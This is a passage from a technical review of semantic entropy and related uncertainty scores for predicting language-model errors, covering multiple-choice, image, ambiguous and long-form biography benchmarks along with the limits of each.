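In Belebele, the models had to reply with the letter of an option, so two answers mean the same if they give the same letter. The benchmark therefore tests whether models understand other languages, but hardly tests clustering in them. On Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy, word overlap and plain entropy all had an AUROC of 0.557, while perplexity reached 0.737. This is probably because the five samples nearly always gave the same letter, so most questions had tied scores on the first three measures. Five samples can easily all agree whether the most likely letter has a probability of 0.95 or 0.80, but perplexity depends on the probability itself, so it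 differs between the two cases.

Answers written out in full would be a harder test. Cherif points out that most entailment models learn mainly from English text and may perform poorly in other languages. A model might also answer a Spanish question sometimes in Spanish and sometimes in English, and the entailment model would then have to match the same fact across both languages. A low AUROC in a language with little training data could come from the entailment model's errors in that language rather than from the answering model's uncertainty.

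### Questions about images

Seifi and colleagues' results cover several answer formats. For multiple-choice questions, they put two answers in the same cluster if both gave the same option. For the other formats, they used a 7-billion-parameter language model to check whether each answer entailed the other.

They also calculated kernel language entropy, which uses the same ten samples and entailment verdicts as semantic entropy, so any difference between the two scores comes from how the verdicts are turned into a number. Kernel language entropy counts the directions in which entailment holds between each pair of answers (none, one or both), then measures how spread out the resulting network is, without grouping answers into clusters. It would count a full date and a bare year as partly alike, whereas semantic entropy would treat them as different.

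Kernel language entropy and semantic entropy were practically equal on multiple-choice questions. On MM-Vet, which asks for short free answers, kernel language entropy scored 0.81 and semantic entropy 0.71. The ten answers to each question there fell into 5.6 clusters on average, compared with 1.4 on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU. With so many clusters, semantic entropy was high on a large share of the questions, which made it hard to rank them. Most of the information about the models' uncertainty was in the samples, though a test of semantic entropy alone might have suggested that this uncertainty is harder to measure on open questions about pictures.

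The results were different on FSVQA, where each answer is one sentence long. P(True) scored 0.72, compared with 0.68 for kernel language entropy and 0.64 for both semantic entropy and token entropy. Seifi and colleagues suggest that P(True) does well because each question depends on a single fact, which the model can judge with a single verdict.

P(True) was also the only score whose AUROC clearly improved with model size. Its average rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for models with 26 billion or more, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. P(True) therefore caught up with kernel language entropy in the largest models, as Farquhar and colleagues had thought it might, while using about a fifth of the computation.

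For each model and score, Seifi and colleagues also chose one threshold using a small mixed sample of questions and applied it to all their benchmarks. A decision counted as right if the system flagged a wrong answer or let a correct one through. On ScienceQA, decisions based on semantic entropy were right 85.2% of the time, but the models answered 84.9% of the questions correctly, so a system that never flagged anything would have been right almost as often. On MMMU, the models answered only 45.8% correctly, so flagging every answer would have been right 54.2% of the time. Decisions based on semantic entropy were right 50.7% of the time at best, even though its AUROC on the same questions was 0.68.

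## Questions on which agreement and correctness come apart

Semantic entropy predicts errors only where wrong answers vary more than correct ones. Some researchers have picked or written questions where this is not the case, either because a model keeps repeating one wrong answer or because many different answers are correct.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model may repeat a falsehood because it learned it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked instead for cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer although it knows the right one. They first asked each question six times, taking the most likely answer once and sampling five more at temperature 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six replies matched the reference exactly. Three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA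 questions and a third of those from Natural Questions.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as a request for help or an instruction to be accurate. The models got 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

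To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it toward truthful answers. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only where the model already has them. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions classified as known, and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This difference supports the classification, but steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected, and in one test on Natural Questions the two rates were only 7% and 5%.

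The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between that token and the second most likely one, and semantic entropy from ten samples at temperature 1. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. An error counted as certain if it fell on the same side of the threshold as most correct answers. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were certain. The table gives the percentages for four models.

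| Model | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, token probability | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 39.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.8 | 22.4 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.9 | 27.4 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 28.7 |

A threshold between two overlapping groups nearly always leaves some errors on the wrong side, so the percentages were almost bound to be above zero. They also don't show how often all ten samples agreed. High-certainty errors tend to recur on the same questions under different prompts, which is better evidence that they are more than noise. For pairs of prompts, Simhi and colleagues took the questions with a high-certainty error under both prompts as a share of those with one under at least one prompt. On Natural Questions,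 with semantic entropy as the measure, this share was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Even so, most of these errors did not recur as certain errors under another prompt. Suppose a model answers "polar bear" in all ten samples under one prompt and "Arctic fox" in all ten under another. The semantic entropy is zero for each prompt but 0.69 nats for the twenty answers combined. Semantic entropy measured with one prompt can therefore greatly understate the model's uncertainty about the fact.

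*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were made with certainty. Two of its six examples are doubtful. In one, a model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but species richness is the usual term. In the other, another model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, but Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake.

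Correct answers mislabeled as errors tend to show up among the confident errors, because models are usually confident when they are right. In the later study, the researchers checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found that one was essentially correct. If that rate holds, and if 80% of correct answers but only 20% of real errors look certain, about one in eleven apparent errors that look certain is a correct answer. Both studies filtered out synonyms and near matches, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors and should have reduced the problem.

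### What a lower temperature does

Both studies repeated the semantic entropy measurement on Mistral at temperature 0.5 and found that errors made with certainty were even more common. The researchers reasonably conclude that these errors aren't specific to temperature 1. But lowering the temperature makes any model's answers agree more, so the increase doesn't show that Mistral was more certain than it had seemed. For example, if a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at temperature 1, ten samples will all give the first answer 11% of the time at that temperature and 55% of the time at 0.5. A rate of certain or consistent error therefore means little without the sampling temperature.

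### Misconceptions and larger models

Common misconceptions are a likely source of errors that a model repeats across samples. On TruthfulQA, which tests for them, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, which averaged 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Both averages are close to zero, so the sampled answers mostly agreed, though taking only five samples at temperature 0.7 would also miss some disagreement. Probes trained on the models' activations reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task.

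Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of larger models' errors, which should lower semantic entropy's AUROC even if it detects inconsistent errors as well as before.

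Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing models can therefore expose mistakes that resampling one model misses. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a programming problem on which Qwen3 8B wrote three programs with the same bug, so its semantic entropy was zero. Pooling programs from an ensemble of models revealed disagreement and flagged the error, although the pooled score no longer measures Qwen's own uncertainty.

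### Different answers that are all acceptable

The opposite problem arises when a question has several good answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 sets of three questions on the same subject. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks information the model would need ("When was that building constructed?"). The answers within a set are similar in length, so neither subject nor answer length, two common reasons for a drop in performance, can explain one here.

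Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters correctly answered 65% to 69% of questions with a single answer and 71% to 77% of questions with several acceptable answers. Yet the best uncertainty scores of every type correlated most strongly with correctness on the single-answer questions. Where several answers were acceptable, scores based on token probabilities could outperform scores based on comparing samples, because comparing samples doesn't distinguish varied correct answers from varied wrong ones.

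When a question lacked information, however, the models rarely asked for clarification and usually picked an interpretation, so their answers could agree even though the question had no definite answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that semantic entropy hardly distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC at this task was 0.54 on AmbigQA, a set of natural questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not. This fits a result from *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several correct answers. Error prediction worsened more from its single-answer to its multi-answer questions than it did between the corresponding parts of AmbigQA, where most questions still call for one answer.

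Ambiguity seems to make errors harder to predict. Ilia and Aziz found a lower AUROC on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict Qwen3 14B's errors from semantic entropy alone, and its prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on AmbigQA. Part of that gap may come from how the answers were graded. The scoring model used for these figures marked 33% of the AmbigQA answers correct, while a second judge marked 53% correct. The two nearly agreed on TriviaQA.

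Using separate networks for ambiguous and clear questions raised the ratios to 0.67 and 0.47. Replacing the true ambiguity labels with predicted ones raised them further, to 0.76 and 0.51. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The predictions may also contain other information about errors, so the smaller gains from the true labels are better evidence of what ambiguity contributes.

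### Missing knowledge and variety in the correct answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) measured both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the correct answers. It used two datasets, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553), and estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key terms. For a question about naming one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

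If p* is this distribution and p is the model's distribution over meanings, then

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{variety in the correct answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{missing knowledge}}.$$

Tomov and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy ranks questions by the last term, the gap between p* and p. Their concordance score can be interpreted like an AUROC. It is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher semantic entropy also has the larger gap.

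| Model | TriviaQA | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The performance of other methods fell similarly. For example, the performance of disagreement between three different models dropped from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on MAQA\*. On the questions with the most varied answers, many scores were even reversed, with higher entropy accompanying a smaller gap.

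These numbers do not measure how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Suppose a model names oxygen with probability 0.96, and heat and fuel with 0.02 each. Its semantic entropy is low, at 0.20 nats, and its gap from the Wikipedia distribution is large, at 1.70, so the test counts this case against semantic entropy even though every answer the model gives is correct. Matching Wikipedia's proportions is a demanding standard for knowledge, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such proportions even with unlimited data.

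Their theoretical argument does not depend on the Wikipedia counts. If a model spreads its answers evenly over three meanings, its semantic entropy is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If all three meanings are correct and equally common, the model lacks no relevant knowledge, but if only one is correct, two thirds of its answers are wrong. The distribution p is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only p can distinguish them.

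*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows what extra information would be needed. If c is the total probability of the correct answers, and H_correct is the entropy among them after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, then

$$H = c\,H_{\text{correct}} + \Big[-c\ln c - \sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} p_i \ln p_i\Big].$$

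If ten samples fall into clusters of 4, 4 and 2, their entropy is 1.05 nats. If the two larger clusters are both correct, 0.55 of this comes from variety among correct answers and 0.50 from the rest. If only one of them is correct, none of the entropy comes from variety among correct answers. Splitting the entropy this way requires knowing which answers are correct, which would make an error detector unnecessary. The formula also doesn't help with consistent errors, since both parts are zero when a model always gives the same wrong answer.

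When answers vary because a question is unclear, a system can try clarifying the question. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. The answer to "What is the lowest # on the FM dial" depends on the country, so answers that differ between countries but agree within each one point to ambiguity rather than ignorance. This method can't work for the fire triangle question, because no clarification would leave a single correct answer.

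Tomov and colleagues also explain why semantic entropy does well on ordinary trivia. These questions have only one correct answer, so high entropy means that the model gives no answer a high probability, including the correct one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model favors the correct answer. But Tomov and colleagues prove that low entropy usually means a small gap when the model's average loss is low, which limits how often it can be confidently wrong. Semantic entropy therefore works on trivia benchmarks partly because models are not too often confident in a false answer there.

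### Whether any result could refute the uncertainty interpretation

Confident wrong answers lower the AUROC, but they don't contradict the uncertainty interpretation, which concerns the model's confidence rather than whether its answers are correct. The paper *Position* argues that most uncertainty methods are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms" that measure internal consistency and cannot detect errors that a model repeats consistently. Defenders of the interpretation can accept this criticism and still hold that consistency is a good measure of the model's confidence.

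Correctness labels cannot test the claim that semantic entropy measures a model's certainty if every low-entropy error is taken to show that the model was sure, and every high-entropy correct answer that it was unsure but lucky. Testing the claim requires evidence of certainty that does not come from the spread of the same answers. Token probabilities are a poor choice because they describe the distribution from which those answers are sampled.

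P(True) is somewhat more independent, since the model judges an answer instead of producing one. If models rated their consistent errors as likely to be true as their correct answers, P(True) would have an AUROC of about 0.5 for telling the two apart. Tan and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75 across four models and two datasets. In most cases, the models rated these errors as less likely to be true than correct answers, even though all fifteen samples had agreed. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 may have kept some of that uncertainty from showing in the samples.

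Another check is to tell a model that it may express doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, this permission turned most of the seemingly confident errors into admissions of uncertainty, so those models had been less sure than they appeared. This test would support the interpretation if models with low semantic entropy kept their answers, right or wrong, while those with high semantic entropy declined to answer.

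Researchers could also train a model on documents about invented facts, where the documents all agree on some facts and conflict on others. They could then check whether semantic entropy is higher for the disputed facts. Because the facts are invented, the result would not depend on whether the answers are true.

Questions with several correct answers threaten the interpretation of semantic entropy as uncertainty more directly than confident errors do. When asked to name something a fire needs, a model may answer heat, fuel and oxygen equally often because all three are correct, and its semantic entropy will still be 1.10 nats. Defining uncertainty as uncertainty about which answer the model will give next would make the interpretation true by definition, but it would then no longer concern doubt about whether an answer is correct. Asking the model to judge each answer separately would help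 show whether such doubt is present. If it rates all three as almost certainly true, the high entropy reflects the number of correct answers rather than low confidence in any of them.

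## Long answers scored as whole texts

A request for a biography has far more acceptable answers than a question about what a fire needs. Two biographies can include different facts, in a different order, and both be entirely true. This is a problem for semantic entropy on whole texts, because it groups two answers together only if they mean the same thing throughout.

### Why long texts rarely share a cluster

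Suppose a model knows 20 facts about a person and includes each in a biography with probability 0.8, independently. Two biographies match on a given fact if both include it or both omit it, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They match on all 20 with probability 0.68²⁰ = 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Under strict clustering, ten biographies will therefore form ten clusters about 98% of the time. The discrete semantic entropy is then ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the maximum, even though every sentence is true. A model that invented half the facts would get the same score, so the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

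Using token probabilities hardly helps. If five of the ten texts have a geometric mean token probability of 0.60 and the other five 0.75, the standard score is 2.296 instead of 2.303. Even under the looser one-way rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies, two of these texts would match only about 6% of the time, so most would still be in clusters of their own.

Farquhar and colleagues did not score whole biographies this way. They write that semantic equivalence is "trickier to apply" to long passages that agree only in part. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and profession in the next. The samples can then differ in meaning even when only the order of the facts is uncertain.

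The number of clusters tends to rise with answer length even among much shorter answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a SQuAD question and the number of clusters they formed. The model's answers averaged about four words across the study's five question-answering datasets. The correlation alone doesn't show that length causes the extra clusters.

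### When the entailment model merges different texts

Methods can also fail in the opposite way, by treating long answers as too similar. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that older methods found unexpectedly high similarity between all pairs of long answers. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (*Embedding Trust*, 2026) had to drop kernel language entropy from their comparison because the entailment verdicts overlapped so much that the calculation became unstable.

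Entailment models are trained mostly on short passages and can process only a limited amount of text at once. *SeSE* (2025), a study of another uncertainty measure, found that the entailment model DeBERTa did poorly even at comparing a long response with a single short claim. If a model judges that two biographies of the same person agree because they share a topic and an opening, it will miss conflicting dates in the fifth paragraph.

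If all ten texts merge into one cluster for every question, semantic entropy is always zero and the AUROC is again 0.5. The number of clusters can therefore show whether the clustering split or merged too much, which the AUROC alone cannot.

### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

Several newer measures avoid the yes-or-no decision about whether two texts mean the same. Nguyen and colleagues use the similarity f between every pair of n answers:

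$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

τ controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. If two questions each have ten answers, all in separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for both. But suppose every pair of different answers has a similarity of 0.9 for the first question and 0.3 for the second. With τ = 1, the new score is −3.21 for the first and −2.70 for the second, so the second counts as more uncertain. Discrete semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is constant within a cluster and minus infinity between clusters.

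This raised the prediction rejection ratio on one-sentence summaries and email subject lines written by Phi-3 Mini. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.26 with ROUGE-L as the quality label, and from 0.37 to 0.64 with BERTScore, which compares embeddings. Some of the ROUGE-L gain may be artificial, because the measure also uses ROUGE-L to compute similarities. But when the researchers computed similarities with the same DeBERTa model that formed the clusters, the ratios were still 0.22 and 0.57. They did not test texts of several sentences.

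LUQ, which stands for long-text uncertainty quantification, compares each sentence of one answer with the whole of another. It works as follows:

1. An entailment model scores how strongly the other answer supports or contradicts the sentence.
2. The support for the sentence is P(entail) / (P(entail) + P(contradict)), which leaves out the neutral verdict.
3. The method averages this support over the sentences and over all pairs of answers, then subtracts the result from 1.

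Suppose a biography has four sentences, and another text supports them with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average support is 0.70, but strict clustering would separate the two texts because of the fourth sentence alone. A variant called LUQ-Atomic first uses ChatGPT to break the answers into single facts.

When the other text doesn't mention a fact, leaving out the neutral verdict makes the support depend on two small probabilities. For example, if the entailment model gives probabilities of 0.04 for entailment, 0.94 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, the support is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 0.67.

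Bhardwaj and colleagues use no entailment model. They turn each whole text into an embedding of length 1 and measure how widely these vectors spread, which they call semantic isotropy. If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities divided by N, the score is

$$\mathcal{I} = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

For two texts with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. The score is 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.29 if c is 0.9 and 0.81 if c is 0.5.

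Embedding-based scores probably detect broad differences in content better than isolated errors. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in short correct answers, a general-purpose embedding model still gave the original and altered versions a mean similarity of 0.91. One wrong date in a 500-word text would presumably change the embedding even less.

### Results on answers of about 500 words

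Bhardwaj and colleagues had three models write about 182 people from a biography dataset, 1,000 TriviaQA topics and 509 books, though GPT-4.1 Mini did not write about the books. They sampled ten texts per topic (up to twenty for TriviaQA) at temperature 0.7 and measured factuality as the share of a text's statements that Wikipedia supports. They labelled the biographies with both FactScore, which extracts about 100 facts per text, and their own Segment-Score, which divides the text into about 28 segments and counts unverifiable ones as false.

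The table gives the percentage of variance in average factuality that each score explains in a linear model. "Pairwise entailment" is the average entailment-based distance between whole texts, computed without clustering them. The isotropy column uses one open embedding model, Nomic v1.

| Topics and label | Writing model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Pairwise entailment | LUQ-Atomic | Isotropy |
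|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FactScore | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 13.6 | 28.0 | 65.7 | 73.7 |
| Biographies, FactScore | Phi 3.5 Mini | 6.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Biographies, FactScore | GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 54.7 |
| Biographies, Segment-Score | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 16 | 26 | 38 | 45 |
| Biographies, Segment-Score | Phi 3.5 Mini | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Biographies, Segment-Score | GPT-4.1 Mini | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 42 |
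| TriviaQA topics, Segment-Score | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
| TriviaQA topics, Segment-Score | Phi 3.5 Mini | 26 | 8 | 12 | 23 | 36 |
| TriviaQA topics, Segment-Score | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Books, Segment-Score | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Books, Segment-Score | Phi 3.5 Mini | 3 | 3 | 6 | 33 | 34 |

Semantic entropy explained almost none of the variance in accuracy outside Llama's biographies. For those biographies it explained 13.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37 in size, compared with 0.81 for LUQ-Atomic. Explained variance doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so some of the small figures could come from cases where higher entropy went with more accurate texts.

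The choice of labels affects the results here too. Switching from FactScore to Segment-Score lowered LUQ-Atomic's figure for Llama's biographies from 65.7% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues had warned that FactScore might favour LUQ-Atomic because both use ChatGPT to split texts into facts. Such a bias can't be the main reason for the drop, because isotropy doesn't split texts and its figure fell by about as much.

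On Llama's TriviaQA topics, LUQ-Atomic explained as little as semantic entropy and less than perplexity, which doesn't compare samples.

Isotropy did best in every row of the table, but its results depend on the embedding model. The full results include exceptions to Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that it beats all the other scores with every embedding model. On Llama's TriviaQA topics, isotropy explained 0% of the variance with the largest Qwen 3 embedding model and 27% with Nomic v1. Isotropy can be calculated without labels, but finding out which embedding model works for a new subject would require them.

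The signal also weakens when a model writes uniformly. GPT-4.1 Mini's isotropy scores on TriviaQA topics were low and close together, and with most embedding models they explained 3% of the variance or less. A larger model, asked to compare texts on 50 topics that the writing models mostly got wrong, described GPT-4.1 Mini's writing as polished and consistently structured, and Llama's as repetitive and uneven. Uniform style can't be the full explanation, because isotropy explained 31% to 47% of the variance on GPT-4.1 Mini's biographies under the same labels. The researchers suggest that ambiguous topic names in TriviaQA may also contribute.

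The comparison of styles also casts doubt on the good results. If a weaker model's style varies more when it writes about subjects it barely knows, the embeddings could spread out because of style as well as conflicting facts. Rewriting all the texts in one style before embedding them would test this.

### An earlier test in which semantic entropy held up better

Zhang and colleagues got better results from semantic entropy on biographies that averaged between 206 and 307 words, depending on the model. They report correlations with FactScore, where −1 would mean that factuality falls in perfect proportion as uncertainty rises:

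| Score | Yi 34B | Tulu 2 70B | Vicuna 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | −0.74 | −0.78 | −0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.56 | −0.51 | −0.59 |
| Plain entropy | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Number of clusters | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

Semantic entropy explains 26% to 34% of the variance here, far more than in most of the later tests. The number of clusters explains at most 7%, so most of the predictive power must come from the token probabilities or from how the method combines them with the clusters. The study cites the 2023 version of semantic entropy, which would equal plain entropy if every text had its own cluster. Its correlations are higher than plain entropy's, which suggests that at least some texts shared a cluster.

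The prompt may have helped by leaving the models less choice about content, since it told them to begin with the person's birth and to include education, career milestones and awards. In the 20-fact example, raising the chance of including each fact from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the chance that two texts match from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 7. The shorter texts, different models and older estimator could also explain the gap between the two studies.

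LUQ's advantage also held when human ratings replaced FactScore. Three people rated 50 of Yi's biographies, and LUQ's correlation with their ratings was −0.69, compared with −0.24 for the number of clusters. The advantage also held for descriptions of diseases, where LUQ's correlation for Yi was −0.71 and semantic entropy's was −0.53. LUQ did worst on GPT-4's biographies, with a correlation of −0.60. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the six models and declined to write about many obscure people, so its texts varied less in factuality.

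A later method, from *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is designed to handle omitted facts better. When the entailment model rates neutral as the most likely label for a sentence, the method compares the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If they differ by more than 0.1, it breaks the sentence into facts and checks each one. Otherwise it skips the sentence, as it would in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. The method also groups sentences by theme, which should make stray remarks count for less.

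Luo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.71 between a theme-based uncertainty score and FactScore on GPT-4.1 Mini's biographies, against −0.57 for LUQ-Atomic. On LongFact, a set of prompts from 38 subject areas, the figures are −0.37 and −0.33. These results call for caution for two reasons. In all eight cases, semantic entropy's reported correlation is 0.75 times LUQ's, to within rounding, which independent measurements would not produce. The published formula also gives themes no influence on the result, because weighting each theme's average uncertainty by its share of the sentences and adding these up gives the ordinary average over all sentences. Yet the paper reports that removing the themes weakens the LongFact correlation from −0.37 to −0.20, so the code and the formula presumably differ.

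### What the graded scores recover

Like semantic entropy, LUQ-Atomic and isotropy predict errors from disagreement between sampled texts. They would also have failed if the models had repeated their errors in every sample. Their success on biographies shows that the samples contained information about errors and that semantic entropy lost much of it, so at least part of semantic entropy's failure on long answers comes from the clustering.

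Clustering compares the texts and then sorts them into groups, and either step can fail separately. The method in the pairwise entailment column still compares whole texts but doesn't group them. Dropping the groups raised the explained variance on Llama's biographies from 13.6% to 28.0%, but for Phi and GPT-4.1 Mini it stayed below 3%. For those two models, it rose substantially only with methods that also changed the comparison, by checking single facts or using embeddings.

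Hoche and colleagues found a similar pattern on short answers. Replacing the entailment model with their encoder, while keeping the groups, raised semantic entropy's mean AUROC from 0.61 to 0.73. Replacing only the groups with a graded measure (a form of kernel language entropy) gave 0.68, and changing both gave 0.76.

These results weaken the critic's argument that semantic entropy fails on new tasks because it only tracked features of the old benchmarks. On long texts, the method can fail even when the variation between answers is informative. But the success of the graded scores does not prove that they measure uncertainty about particular facts. Zhang and colleagues found that models were less accurate, and LUQ scores higher, for people with less coverage on Wikipedia. A score that only reflected how obscure a person was would also correlate with factuality. A prediction from Wikipedia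 page views alone would be a useful baseline, like the question-only classifier that Seo and colleagues used. A comparison among equally obscure people would also be useful.

A score for a whole text also has limited practical use. GPT-4's biographies contained about 52 facts on average, and about 81% of them were correct. Even a perfect ranking of the biographies by accuracy would not show which ten or so facts in a typical biography were false.

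## Long answers scored claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, asked the model questions about every claim, and calculated semantic entropy over the answers. A short answer to a specific question usually has one meaning, so clustering can work much as it does for trivia. Scoring each claim separately also shows where in the text an error may be, which a single score for the whole text can't do.

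### From a paragraph to a score for each claim

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It has instructions to avoid yes-no questions and not to give away the claim's details.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
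4. An entailment model clusters the three answers together with the claim itself, and the method calculates discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Each question has four texts to cluster, the original claim and three answers, so it can score only 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39 nats. Including the claim lets the method flag claims that the model consistently contradicts. In an example from *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote that Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, was an Irish architect. When asked for his profession three times, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. With the claim included, the four texts form two pairs and score 0.69. If all three answers had been "civil engineer", their entropy alone would have been zero, but adding the claim would have raised it to 0.56.

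Three of the model's five sampled texts supported the claim that Byrne was an architect, and the one that Fan and colleagues analyzed also described a firm, a tower and two awards that the model had invented for him. All 11 of its claims were false. Farquhar and colleagues' prompt includes the earlier text, so a mistake like this could affect the new answers, because a model given text about an architect will probably name an architecture prize. *IUQ* uses a separate session for its questions, without the biography.

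### The test on 21 biographies

For their test, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The biographies averaged 442 characters and yielded 150 claims. The researchers checked the claims by hand and found 45 false.

They compared semantic entropy with two baselines. One was a version of P(True), in which GPT-4 received the new answers labelled as "brainstormed ideas" and judged ten times whether the original answer was true. The share of "yes" replies was the confidence score. For the other, they asked GPT-4 once whether the claim was likely to be true. A single yes or no sorts claims into only two groups, which limits the AUROC. For example, if GPT-4 rejected 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, the AUROC would be 0.75.

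According to the paper, semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both baselines, though the values appear only in a bar chart. But when the most doubtful 20% of claims were rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy.

This test is very small, with one model and 21 people. For an AUROC near 0.8, 45 false and 105 true claims would give a standard error of about 0.04 if the claims were independent. But there are about seven claims about each person, and a model that gets someone's profession wrong will often get related facts wrong too, so the real standard error is larger. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of mistakes. They ran the question prompt twice for each claim because the questions from a single run sometimes missed obvious aspects of the claim.

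### A comparison on 900 prompts

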